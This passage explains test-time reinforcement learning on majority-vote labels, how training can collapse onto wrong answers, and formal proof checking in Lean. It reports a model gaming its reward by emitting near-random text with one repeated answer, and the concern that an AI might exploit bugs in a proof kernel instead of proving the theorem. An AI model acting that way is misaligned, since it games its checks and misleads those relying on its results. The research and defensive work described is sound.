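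After training on the test questions without their answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond, where there are few options and wrong answers often match, its score fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. The trained models also beat the majority vote of the original model, so they were doing more than memorising the answers that won the vote.

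Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller 1.5B model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones, which would be odd if difficulty were what held it back. After training, its solutions to the easiest problems were 73% shorter, and 71.2% were right. It may have learned mainly to finish its solutions and state an answer clearly.

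Zuo and colleagues also explain why training can work even when the vote is often wrong. Early in training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. Suppose ten duck chains end in $26 three times, in the correct $18 once, and in six other numbers once each. The label is then $26, which is wrong, but the six chains with other numbers correctly earn 0, so six of the ten rewards are right.

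This reward accuracy offers limited reassurance, because in the example the three chains that earn a reward are all wrong and the one right chain earns nothing. Training on this question alone would teach the model to answer $26. The method must therefore succeed because the model learns something from the questions the majority gets right that helps it with the rest.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse what happens on a single question. In one version of their model, each chain's reward is the probability that another chain agrees with it. If p_a is the share of chains that give answer a, that share grows at a rate proportional to

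p_a − Σ p_b², summed over all answers b

Suppose the wrong answer $26 starts at 40%, the right answer $18 at 30%, and three other answers at 10% each. The sum of the squared shares is 0.28, so $26 and $18 both gain share at first while the other three lose it. But $26 grows faster, which raises the sum, and once the sum exceeds the share of $18, that share begins to shrink too. Eventually nearly every chain gives $26. A vote leaves the losing answers available, but this training can remove the right answer from the samples altogether, and then even a perfect checker couldn't select it.

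A bonus for rare answers can prevent the collapse if it is strong enough. In an experiment on MATH-500, compared with ordinary TTRL, it kept more right answers among the samples but made a single chain less accurate. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike cannot change their order, so it cannot correct a wrong majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that, without outside labels, a wrong but decisive majority looks just as reliable as a right one.

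Collapse can also spread across questions. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority answers to three sets of problems. On two of them, the model's best results matched those from training on true answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps, then fell sharply as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. When all chains give the same answer, the vote is unanimous and each chain earns the full reward.

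Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping before the decline, using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when. This works, but it requires some of the labels that the method was meant to avoid. Like the vote it comes from, the reward does not depend on the steps.

### Formal proof

In mathematics, software can check every step without learning from examples to recognize errors. The author writes the statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and previously proved results. A missing justification, which a human reader might fill in or overlook, makes the proof fail.

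Writing such proofs used to take people far longer than writing ordinary ones. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) now call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with Lean code. It has since withdrawn three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. In November, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

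The kernel is also software, and AI models have become good at finding bugs in it. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (*Riemann con leche*, 2026) had not seen this happen unless someone asked for it, but took the bugs seriously enough to build con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Mathematicians used it to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to de Moura (*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026), a single command now rechecks a proof with several independent kernels, which are unlikely to share the same bug.

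A successful check still has to be about the right statement. These two lines claim that the duck problem comes to 18 and to 26:

```lean
example : (16 - 3 - 4) * 2 = 18 := rfl
example : (16 - 3) * 2 = 26 := rfl
```

Lean accepts both, because both equations are true. It would reject 16 − 3 − 4 = 8, the calculation error in the $16 chain, but it can't detect that the second line leaves out the muffins, because nothing in the code refers to Janet or her eggs. In research mathematics, the fault can be subtler. For example, a definition may leave out a condition, which makes the theorem much easier to prove than the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that Lean code is an important signal, but that AI-written code needs some tests first. As of mid-November, nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's papers.

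This is manageable for a famous conjecture, since many experts can inspect one formal statement and its definitions. Word problems each need a new formal statement, and a model writing it can misread the question just as it does when it writes a PAL program.
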